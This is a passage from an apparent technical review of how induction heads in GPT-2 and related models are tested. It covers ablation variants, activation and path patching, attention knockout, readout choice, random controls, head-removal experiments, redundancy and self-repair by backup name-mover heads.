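Resampling the informative head misleads because half the time the replacement comes from a prompt with the other answer, so it favours the wrong token. Resampling an induction head on random blocks should have a similar effect. The head's output from another prompt would raise the logit of some unrelated token, which is worse than raising no logit at all.

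Mean ablation avoids both problems here, but the average depends on the inputs used to compute it. If those inputs are all examples of one task, the average may still encode that task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use this property to find function-vector heads, whose output summarises the task shown by the examples in a prompt. They insert a head's average output for a task into prompts with scrambled answers and measure how far the correct answer recovers. The average can also be a value that the head never writes. For example, if a head writes two opposite vectors equally often, its average is zero, and later components may respond to that unusually. *Thinking Sparks!* also reports that its versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

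Optimal ablation chooses the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model as close as possible to the original model's own predictions:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is its prediction when the head's output is replaced with $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss between the two. $a^*$ has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less damage than $a^*$. Replacing the head's output with random values does the average damage of many constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

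When GPT-2 small had to choose the right name, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage that the older methods measure therefore seems to come from spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from a careful method that takes the replacement from a prompt with other names. Its rank correlation with that method was 0.590, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

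These problems matter less for heads that seem unused. If zeroing a head does almost no damage, optimal ablation must also do almost none on the same inputs, because it gives the smallest damage. Spoofing can make an idle head look important, but it is unlikely to explain why a head looks idle. This reasoning requires Li and Janson's measure, which counts any departure from the original predictions. Average loss on the correct token is not enough, because it can stay the same when a head helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The reasoning also applies only to the inputs tested, and it doesn't rule out that another head supplies the same thing.

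A programming error can matter more than the choice of replacement. GPT-2's code joins the 12 heads' outputs of 64 numbers each into one vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Removing a head requires zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. After it, each number mixes contributions from all 12 heads, so zeroing 64 of them removes part of every head's contribution. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the wrong method's results had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct method's, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

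### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a head is necessary, meaning that performance suffers without it, but not whether it is sufficient, meaning that restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. Activation patching can test both, using a clean prompt on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted prompt on which it doesn't. For induction, the clean prompt could be a random block followed by its copy, and the corrupted prompt could replace the first block with an unrelated one.

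Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. In noising, one runs the model on the clean prompt but inserts the head's output from the corrupted run. In denoising, one runs it on the corrupted prompt and inserts the head's output from the clean run. Dividing each change by the full gap between the two prompts gives

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{noised}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{m_{\text{denoised}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

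In the TransformerLens example, the logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, which swap the repeated name. A denoising patch that raised the corrupted logit difference to 0 would score 0.5.

If every head added its own amount to $m$, necessity and sufficiency would be equal. They differ when components interact. Suppose the behaviour needs either head A or head B, a simple form of redundancy. Noising A alone changes nothing because B is intact, while denoising A alone restores everything, so A has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would conclude that both heads were unused, which makes denoising particularly valuable for studying heads that seem unused. If the behaviour needs both heads, A has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

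It is easy to read too much into sufficiency, because a late component's input already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with " Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of " Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, although the head is just as necessary. Restoring only the head does not, since the corrupted prompt no longer contains " Peace".

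The choice of corrupted prompt also matters, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in a leader's name, patching will miss a component that registers that the answer should be a country. Researchers have sometimes corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, but Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found signs that this disrupts the model more generally. In GPT-2 small, the name-mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name in clean prompts. Replacing the repeated name with another name moved their attention cleanly to the new answer, whereas adding noise to the repeated name split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing tokens wherever possible.

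### Attention knockout

An induction head's attention pattern is what makes it a candidate, so it is useful to remove only that part of its behaviour. Attention knockout does this by blocking chosen attention links. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, add a mask $B_{ij}$ to the attention scores before the softmax:

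$$s_{ij} \to s_{ij} + B_{ij}, \qquad B_{ij} = -\infty \text{ for a blocked link, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Blocking a link between two positions stops one from attending to the other. Geva and colleagues blocked the links from the last position to the subject of a factual sentence, in all the heads of nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, to find out in which layers information moves from the subject to the last position. Blocking these links in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

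For a high-scoring head, one would block only that head's links from each position in the second block to its induction target. If this has little effect but ablating the whole head has a large effect, the head matters for something other than its induction pattern.

Blocking a link also strengthens the others, because the softmax makes the remaining shares add up to 1. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the induction target, 0.3 on the first token and 0.1 elsewhere, blocking the link to the target raises the other two shares to 0.75 and 0.25. This hardly matters if the first token's vector is small. Otherwise, it is cleaner to leave the attention shares unchanged and delete the blocked position's term from the head's output.

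Knockout blocks one route for information, but the same information may arrive by another. A second head can read the same position, or an earlier layer may have copied that position's contents elsewhere. Blocking any links in a layer may do some harm, so the result also needs a comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares each knockout with others that block different kinds of links in the same layers.

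### Path patching

Ablation and ordinary patching change everything that depends on a head. Path patching changes the head's output only as one chosen later component receives it. If the receiver is the unembedding, path patching measures the head's direct effect. If the receiver is the key input of an induction head, path patching measures K-composition when the model runs, rather than the potential for it in the weights.

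*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* puts this in a general form. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. One can write it with a separate copy of the input $x$ for every route from input to output:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

With all four copies equal, this is the original network. Replacing only $x_3$ with another input corrupts the route through both layers and nothing else. To test a hypothesis about which routes matter, one gives the original input to those routes and a different input to all the others, then checks how much the output changes:

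$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change with only the other routes corrupted}}{\text{average change with every route corrupted}}$$

In the paper, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood Research applied a version of this to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer, on ordinary web text. Their baseline corrupted every route through the two heads, which changed the loss by an average of 0.702 nats per token, counting increases and decreases alike. They then restored only the routes in the textbook circuit: the current token to the queries, the previous-token head to the keys, and the attended token to the values. This explained just 28.2% of the effect, rising to 48.6% when they also let information about those tokens pass through other heads in the first layer. Testing each input separately showed that the keys were the least well explained, at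 55.8% even after the change, compared with 86.2% for the values. This fits the earlier evidence that exact matching explains only part of what an induction head does.

Path patching can also distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. An early head may affect the output only through a later head, or it may affect the output directly while the later head reads the early head's output and amplifies or cancels its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patching and then using path patching, which makes sense because the number of paths grows very quickly with depth.

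### Readouts

The measure $m$ decides what counts as harm. Four readouts are common in work on induction heads.

The first is the induction gain. Wang feeds the model a start-of-sequence token, a block of 128 random tokens and an exact copy, and averages over 32 such prompts:

$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the second block}$$

The effect of an intervention is the share of the gain it destroys, $1 - G_{\text{ablated}} / G_{\text{clean}}$. If the losses on the first and second blocks are 12 and 2 nats, the gain is 10, and an ablation that raises the second loss to 3 destroys 10% of it. If the ablation instead raised the losses to 13 and 3, the gain would still be 10 even though the model had become worse at predicting the copy, so it is best to report both losses as well. A share above 100% means the second block has become harder to predict than the first.

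The loss on natural text covers everything the model does, and Wang uses it to check for general damage. But it is insensitive to rare uses, because a head that lowers the loss by one nat on one token in 500 changes the average by only 0.002 nats.

A third readout is meant to measure how much the model gains from a long context. It is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt average over 10,000 documents. This difference can grow even when the model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most other heads seemed to improve this measure, probably because some tokens can be predicted from either context or ordinary knowledge of the language. If an ablation damages that knowledge, context reduces the loss on those tokens by more, and the difference grows.

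Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly after seeing some examples of a task. Yin and Steinhardt use 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks, and each prompt contains ten examples followed by a question. Many papers call both few-shot accuracy and the 50th-to-500th-token difference "in-context learning", but Yin and Steinhardt found that heads that matter for one may matter little for the other.

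Another drawback of accuracy is that it changes only when the model's top answer changes. In Huang's test, GPT-2 small had to finish a repetition of four common words. It got 99.5% right, but its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. Its confidence could therefore fall considerably without changing its answers. On simple sums it got 0% right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy.

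Log-probability is more sensitive, but it saturates. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct token's logit. Removing the head raises the loss by 0.62 nats if the model originally gave that token a probability of 0.5, but by only 0.017 nats if the probability was 0.99, even though the head's contribution to the logit is the same. GPT-2 is often very confident on exact repetitions, so an induction head could easily look unused for this reason.

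Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, since it stays roughly proportional to what components write. Plain probability can miss heads with a negative effect. Zhang and Nanda found that the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 on their corrupted prompts, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, by their criterion, probability failed to detect L11H10, while the logit difference detected it. But the logit difference can mislead when the model strongly favours the wrong token on a corrupted prompt, because a patch that merely breaks the model will bring the two logits closer together and look like an improvement.

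### Matched random controls

Removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so the effect of removing a head means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other heads. The standard comparison is a matched random control, which is the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers. The layers are matched because some are more sensitive than others. In Huang's test, which used zero ablation, random heads from anywhere in GPT-2 small had an average effect of 0.029 nats, compared with 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers as the five most important heads.

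Wang's results for GPT-Neo, a different model about the size of GPT-2 small, show why an ablation needs a control. Ablating a group of 32 heads that included the five highest-scoring induction heads destroyed 101.3% of the induction gain. Ablating random sets of 32 heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, so the 101.3% is almost no evidence about that group in particular. In GPT-2 large, ablating random sets of 184 heads destroyed 20.3%. Both controls had to include a few heads from the group being tested, because some layers had too few others.

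The number of control sets limits how strong the conclusion can be. If $k$ of $B$ control sets have at least as large an effect as the heads under test, Huang computes

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With five control sets, as in Wang's experiments, $p$ cannot go below 0.17 even if the tested heads beat all of them. Huang uses 1,000 sets, which allows $p$ to go as low as 0.001. But drawing more controls does not help when testing a single head. L5H5 shares its layer with 11 other heads, and one of them, L5H1, is also high-scoring. That leaves ten proper controls, so the lowest possible $p$ is 0.09.

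Heads can pass such a test without being specific to induction. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effect on half of the prompts (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) and tested them on the other half, so that chance selection would not inflate the result. Together they easily beat both kinds of control, with an average effect of 0.412 nats per head. None of them is among Wang's five high-scoring heads, and four are in the first two layers. Huang then checked whether they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, relative to random heads. The first run was suggestive ($p = 0.078$), but a larger one was not ($p = 0.274$). These heads may well do something that GPT-2 needs for any text, or write a nearly constant vector that zeroing removes.

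Random heads may also write much smaller vectors than the head under test, so removing them is a milder intervention. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, addresses this by measuring how much effect any change of the same size at the same place would have. For a head in GPT-2, one could add a random vector with the same length as the difference between the head's normal output and the replacement.

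Comparing a head with controls can more easily show that it matters than that it doesn't. If the head's effect is not clearly larger than the controls' effects, that may only mean that there were too few prompts or controls. A confidence interval for the head's effect is more convincing evidence that the head is unused, provided that even the interval's upper end is small and the readout had room to change.

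## What happens when GPT-2's high-scoring heads are removed

The most direct way to test whether GPT-2 uses its high-scoring heads is to remove them and see how well the model still copies. Wang did this in August 2026 for GPT-2 small, medium and large. GPT-2 small lost most of its ability to copy a random block, but the two larger models lost very little of it.

### Removing the top five heads

Wang ranked the heads in each model by induction score, ablated the top five together, and measured the induction gain on repeated blocks of 128 random tokens.

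Wang used mean ablation and computed each head's average over every position in similar repeated blocks. The losses below are in nats.

| Model | Heads removed | First-block loss | Second-block loss | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 12.61 to 12.51 | 0.21 to 7.65 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | L7H2, L9H9, L11H1, L12H1, L18H5 | 12.60 to 12.44 | 0.20 to 0.62 | 4.7% |
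| GPT-2 large | L16H0, L16H9, L17H4, L19H4, L22H17 | 12.56 to 12.46 | 0.24 to 0.59 | 3.6% |

The first-block losses are higher than the 10.8 nats a uniform guess would give, because GPT-2 puts most of its probability on tokens that would be plausible in ordinary text.

When second-block losses are converted to probabilities, intact GPT-2 small typically gives the right token a probability of 0.81, and removing the five heads lowers this to about 1 in 2,100. The probability falls from 0.82 to 0.54 in GPT-2 medium and from 0.79 to 0.55 in GPT-2 large. These drops in the larger models are noticeable, but they look negligible as a share of a 12.4-nat gain. Saturation also hides some of the effect. If every token had the average loss, the log-odds of the right token would fall by about 9.1 in small, 1.4 in medium and 1.1 in large. The larger models still lose far less, but the gap is smaller than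 a comparison of 60.8% with 4.7% suggests.

Only part of the lost gain in the larger models comes from worse copying. In GPT-2 medium, the first-block loss fell by 0.16 nats, which lowers the gain even if copying stays the same. If we count only the rise in second-block loss, the five heads account for about 3.4% of the gain in medium and 2.8% in large.

In GPT-2 small, the effect is specific to these heads. Wang also ablated five random sets of five heads from the same layers, and the most damaging set removed only 1.4% of the gain. Removing the high-scoring heads raised the loss on natural text by just 0.09 nats.

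Wang's controls for the larger models are less useful here because they match much bigger sets of heads. In GPT-2 medium, removing random sets of 47 heads destroyed a median of 2.0% of the gain. Removing only the top five heads destroyed more than twice as much, so those five probably contribute something. There is no similar comparison for GPT-2 large, where the random sets had 184 heads.

### Why five heads might matter less in larger models

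The same share of heads as was removed from GPT-2 small would be 13 in GPT-2 medium and 25 in GPT-2 large. Wang did not test removing that many, so it is still possible that the larger models have many more high-scoring heads that can do the same job.

However, the number of heads can't be the whole explanation. Wang ran the same test on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 1,024 heads to GPT-2 large's 720. Removing its top five heads eliminated 41.3% of the gain and raised its second-block loss from 0.41 to 5.43. Either GPT-2 medium and large spread copying over unusually many heads, or their five highest-scoring heads are not the ones that matter most. The second explanation is plausible because the induction score doesn't measure what a head writes.

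### Finding a community of heads from the weights

Wang also removed a larger group of heads from GPT-2 small. Wang found this group by looking for heads whose weights let them communicate strongly with one another.

1. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang computed the composition score $C$ described earlier, once each for K-, Q- and V-composition. This gave 28,512 scores.
2. Wang compared each score with the others for the same kind of composition and the same number of layers between the heads:

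$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and a few extreme scores barely affect it. Wang kept the 1,051 scores that stood out most, using a threshold that should limit false positives to about 5% of those kept. Wang then linked two heads if they had at least one of these connections, with more weight for two or three, which joined 133 of the 144 heads into one network. The Louvain algorithm divided this network into communities by looking for groups with more link weight inside them than one would expect from how well connected each head is.

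The result was five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The community of 30 contained all five high-scoring heads, the previous-token head L4H11 and two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Random assignment to groups of these sizes would put all five high-scoring heads together only about 0.2% of the time. But all five have L4H11 as their strongest K-composition partner, so their grouping is not very surprising.

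Louvain is partly random, so Wang ran it ten times. The five heads stayed together every time, but the groupings varied. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, the other nine runs averaged 0.84 against the one Wang used, and the lowest was 0.67. Which borderline heads are included in the 30 is therefore a little arbitrary.

No text was used to draw these community boundaries. However, Wang chose to remove this community because it contained the high-scoring heads, so behaviour did affect that choice.

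### Removing the community in parts

Wang then ablated different parts of the community, each against five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Rise in natural-text loss | Gain lost | Random sets, median | Random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five high-scoring heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
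| The other 24 | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

With the whole community removed, the second-block loss was 11.76 nats, close to the first-block loss of 12.41, so GPT-2 small had almost stopped benefiting from the repetition.

The table gives good evidence that GPT-2 small has ways of copying besides the five high-scoring heads. Removing those five left 39.2% of the gain. Removing the other 25 heads as well eliminated most of the remainder, so about a third of the original gain survived without the top five but depended on the other 25.

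The 72.9% loss from removing only the 25 heads is harder to interpret. Wang attributes it to redundant mechanisms that tests of single heads miss. But the 25 include L4H11 and possibly other heads that supply what the high-scoring heads match on, so the top five may have lost their input even though they were still in place. Checking whether the top five still attended to the induction target would help separate these explanations.

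The losses give some support to the lost-input explanation. Removing the top five heads raised the second-block loss by 7.44 nats in the intact model, but by only 2.70 nats after the other 25 were removed. A smaller rise is expected if the top five had already stopped working properly, although the loss also had less room to rise by then.

Removing L4H11 alone destroyed 1.9% of the gain and removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%, but removing all 25 destroyed 72.9%. The 13.5% is weak evidence about those 24 heads, because removing one of the five random sets destroyed 36.1%, though that set may have included some of the high-scoring heads. Wang describes the high-scoring heads outside the top five as "individually near-inert", but the paper gives a separate result for only one of them, L4H11. The next section discusses why the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect.

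The community also contains name movers and a previous-token head, so the 94.7% doesn't measure what 30 induction heads do.

### The same test in GPT-2 medium and large

In GPT-2 medium, the corresponding community has 47 heads, including the top five. Removing the other 42 eliminated 75.4% of the gain, and removing all 47 eliminated 93.4%. Removing random sets of 47 heads eliminated a median of 2.0%.

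These figures suggest that the top five heads in GPT-2 medium can do more than their removal from the intact model indicates. Removing them raised the second-block loss by 0.42 nats when every other head was working, but by 2.22 nats, from 9.48 to 11.70, once the other 42 high-scoring heads were gone. Saturation explains part of this difference, because the two effects are closer in log-odds, at roughly 1.4 and 2.2. Still, removing heads that did nothing useful for copying should not have raised the loss in either case.

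The results for GPT-2 large are much less informative. Its community has 184 heads, a quarter of the model's heads, and removing random sets of that size destroyed more than 20% of the induction gain. Removing the community raised the first-block loss from 12.56 to 14.73 nats and the loss on natural text by 4.8 nats, which leaves the model too damaged for the induction gain to mean much.

The community in GPT-2 large also includes only four of the top five heads. Removing those four reduced the gain by 1.0%, while removing all five reduced it by 3.6%. Either the head outside the community accounts for most of the effect, or the five heads partly compensate for one another's removal.

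Wang also disrupted copying in the larger models in a different way, by deleting two directions from the residual stream. Wang found the ten directions that attention heads, the embeddings and the unembedding share most, then chose the two most closely tied to GPT-2's position vectors relative to its token embeddings. Deleting these two before every layer destroyed 92.3% of the gain in small, 82.5% in medium and 81.8% in large. Deleting two random directions destroyed a median of at most 1.3%.

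GPT-2 medium still copies well without its top five heads, but it stops copying well when two of the 1,024 dimensions of its residual stream are deleted. This would make sense if many heads can copy but all of them rely on the same signals about position. Deleting the two dimensions also raised the loss on natural text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, so they matter for more than induction.

### Removing heads one at a time

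Wang's paper has no table showing what happens when each high-scoring head is removed separately. The closest thing for GPT-2 small is an experiment in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026), which altered part of a head's query-key matrix and left the rest of the head alone. Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$W_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^\top\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(W_{QK} - W_{QK}^\top\right)$$

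If only the symmetric part remains, the attention score between two vectors stays the same when they swap roles as query and key. Induction needs the roles to differ, because the query encodes the current token while the key encodes the token before the one attended to.

Deleting the antisymmetric part of L5H1 raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77. This increase was 15 times the next-largest, so the next-largest was about 0.1. The same deletion in L4H11 raised the loss by about 50%, which is also about 0.1. By this test, L5H1 matters a great deal, while L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 individually make little difference.

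But this differs from removing a head. L5H1 may have attended to the wrong tokens and copied them, which could do more harm than writing nothing. The other four heads may also have found the induction target using the symmetric part. None of the summary statistics of the weights tested in the paper predicted which heads needed the antisymmetric part.

Huang removed whole heads, but the five with the largest individual effects included none of the five that Wang showed to be important by joint ablation.

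The earliest large set of single-head ablations gave a much simpler result. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on models with one to six layers, repeating them throughout training. They tested each ablation on 10,000 stretches of text and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models without MLPs, almost all of this drop in loss seemed to come from induction heads.

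They featured an unusual ablation that keeps attention patterns fixed. They recorded where every head attended in the intact model, then zeroed one head while making the others attend to the same places. Removing the head could then change what later heads wrote, but not where they attended. This suits induction heads, which write to the output, but it would hide the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to determine where an induction head attends.

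These results don't transfer easily to GPT-2. The models tested had at most 72 heads, half as many as GPT-2 small, so they may have had fewer spare heads. Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, where the effect of removing several heads is not simply the sum of the effects of removing each one. They did not ablate heads in their large models, partly because a larger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer.

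### Removing every head above a threshold

One can also remove every head whose score exceeds a threshold, rather than a fixed number of heads. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, using models with GPT-2's architecture that they trained on Wikipedia text and on samples of 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from FineWeb, a web dataset.

The test was based on a memory experiment in psychology. The prompt listed 500 common tokens in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. The test measured the probability the model gave to each listed token as the next token. A model that performs induction should favour the token that followed the repeated one in the list. During training, the probability of that token rose about tenfold.

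Removing all heads with an induction score above 0.01 eliminated the preference for the following token. These heads were about 5% of the total, which would be seven heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, especially in the models trained on FineWeb.

The 0.01 threshold is less strict than the usual 0.4, even after accounting for how the score is calculated. Mistry and colleagues divide by all the attention in the prompt, including the first block, where there is nothing to match. If they used a list of 500 tokens and its copy, a perfect head would score about 0.5, and evenly spread attention would score 0.0007, which is the average they report before training. A score of 0.01 would then mean that a head puts only about 2% of its attention on the induction target. Some of the heads they removed may therefore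 have been weak induction heads that a top-five list would leave out.

This is good evidence that a GPT-2-sized model can depend on its high-scoring heads as a group. It doesn't show whether each head matters individually, and OpenAI's own GPT-2 models may have developed different heads.

### How the effect grows with the number of heads

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* applies the same recall test to newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and removes between 1 and 300 heads in order of induction score. In Google's open model Gemma-2-9b, the effect was far from gradual. The table shows the probability of the token that followed the repeated one, averaged over 5,000 shuffled lists.

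| Heads removed | Highest-scoring heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

After 20 removals, the high-scoring heads looked no more important than random ones. After 30, the probability had fallen by 97%. The model may have been able to copy until too few of these heads remained, or one of the heads ranked 21 to 30 may have been particularly important. Removing 30 random heads also did considerable damage, so not all of the drop is specific to induction.

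Other models behaved differently. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads halved the probability of the following token and removing ten cut it by about three quarters, while removing the same number of random heads barely changed it. Llama-3.1-8B gave the following token a probability of only 0.001 even when intact, so removing heads could not lower it much.

Llama did much better with examples of the task. The prompt showed it lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and then a new list to reproduce. The version trained to follow instructions continued in the right order 98% of the time. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced this to 28%, and removing 50 random heads reduced it to 90%. But the results were noisy. In the version without instruction training, accuracy was 54% after removing 25 high-scoring heads and 46% after removing 25 random heads.

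These figures come from zero ablation. The study also used a form of mean ablation, which reduced recall less. It averaged the attention scores rather than the head's output, so each ablated head spread its attention evenly over the prompt and still output an average of the information from the prompt. Wang's version of mean ablation removes that information too.

For GPT-2 medium and large, Wang's top-five ablation gives only one point on a curve like Gemma's. Removing the top 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads, and comparing the results with removing random sets of the same sizes, would show whether copying in these models also collapses once enough high-scoring heads are gone.

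## Redundancy and self-repair

If several heads do the same job, copying should still work after a few of them are removed, then collapse as more are removed. Copying can continue either because the remaining heads are enough as they are or because later components change their output to compensate for the missing head. An ordinary ablation looks much the same in both cases.

### Saturation

Suppose three heads each add 8 to the right token's logit, and the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary all have a logit of 0. If $k$ of the heads are working, the loss is

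$$L(k) = \ln\left(1 + 50{,}256\, e^{-8k}\right)$$

| Heads working | Logit of the right token | Its probability | Loss in nats | Cost of removing one more head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 0.999998 | 0.000002 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.056 | 2.88 | 7.94 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00002 | 10.82 | – |

Removing the first head raises the loss by only 0.05% of the 10.82 nats by which the three heads together reduce it. The heads are identical and each removal lowers the logit by 8, so whichever head a researcher removes first will look unused. The loss barely changes because the model already gave the correct answer a probability near 1, not because another component changed its output in response.

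Accuracy is even less sensitive to removing heads. With one head left, the right token still has the highest logit, so the model would get every answer right until the last head was removed. The right token's logit shows each head's contribution as soon as that head is removed.

On repeated random blocks, GPT-2 is less saturated than this on average. The intact models in Wang's experiments had a loss of about 0.2 nats on the second block, compared with almost zero here. But an average of 0.2 could come from many tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly and a few that it predicts very badly, so saturation is worth checking token by token.

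### Why a small model forms several induction heads

The small model that Singh and colleagues trained behaved much like this example. It had two layers, each with eight heads, and no MLPs. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the characters. The model had to give that character's label. The labels were random in every prompt, so the model had to look them up rather than memorise them.

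The trained model got 99.99% of its training prompts right. All eight heads in the second layer behaved somewhat like induction heads, and Head 3 was the strongest. Removing it lowered accuracy to about 98%, while removing any other head made almost no difference.

Singh and colleagues then kept one second-layer head at a time and removed the other seven. Head 3 alone got about 98% accuracy, roughly the same as the other seven heads together without it. Head 2 alone got 75%, and Head 5 alone got 65%. Guessing between the two labels in the prompt would give 50%. Heads 2 and 5 could therefore each do part of the task, even though they looked unused in the usual ablation test.

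They also switched the heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The loss fell with each addition, even when they left out Head 3. These drops are good evidence that every head can help. They describe the heads as additive, but the result doesn't show that the heads' contributions add up exactly.

The previous-token heads in the first layer were redundant too. Removing them one at a time suggested that only one of the three mattered much, but each was enough to support at least one of the strongest induction heads. GPT-2 small may have similar redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies L2H2 as a previous-token head as well as L4H11, which might help explain why removing L4H11 alone reduced copying so little.

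To find out why the model forms more induction heads than it needs, Singh and colleagues retrained it from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Every version eventually learned the task about as well as the full model, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up training, even though the finished model can do without most of them.

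Later heads may form to correct the mistakes that Head 3 still makes, but the evidence is mixed. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training prompts wrong. If Head 5 had specialised in those prompts, it should have done better on them than on the rest, but it got only 56% of them right, compared with 65% overall. These prompts may simply be harder. The heads did specialise somewhat in copying. When the researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, Head 3 made more mistakes on two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those two.

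This model learned a single task almost perfectly, so its accuracy was bound to saturate. GPT-2 splits many more tasks among its heads, so it may have less spare capacity for copying.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Redundancy becomes harder to study when later components react to an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this reaction as

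$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit from ablating a head, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in that head's direct effect, so self-repair is the difference between the total and direct effects described earlier. In the saturation example both changes are −8, so there is no self-repair. If the difference is negative for a head that normally helps, later components contribute less to the right token's logit without it.

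The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small. When the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names, the three heads that contribute most directly to the answer are the name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that ablating all three together lowered the logit difference between the names by only 5%. Other heads took over, and the paper calls eight of them backup name movers.

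Four of the eight heads attend and write much as name movers do. Two copy both names equally, one prefers the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers its logit. The researchers chose the eight using a 2% cutoff for effect size after the ablation, and they describe the cutoff as arbitrary.

The ablation cannot have changed the outputs of two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, because they are in layer 9 and the ablated heads are in layers 9 and 10, so their inputs stayed the same. They may still matter more once the name movers are gone, but they are more like the heads in the saturation example than true backups.

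The copy-suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also contributed, because removing the name movers left them with much less of a prediction to suppress. L11H10 became less negative, and L10H7 began to favour the right name.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component contributed to the repair. If a component's direct effect is $x_c$ before the ablation and $y_c$ after it, its share is

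$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The copy-suppressing heads L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. When a name mover copies a name, these heads attend more to names, while backup heads attend less. Removing the name mover reverses both changes, and each reversal raises the correct name's logit.

This explanation is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream that directly predicts the name has little influence on self-repair, so the later heads must also be responding to something else.

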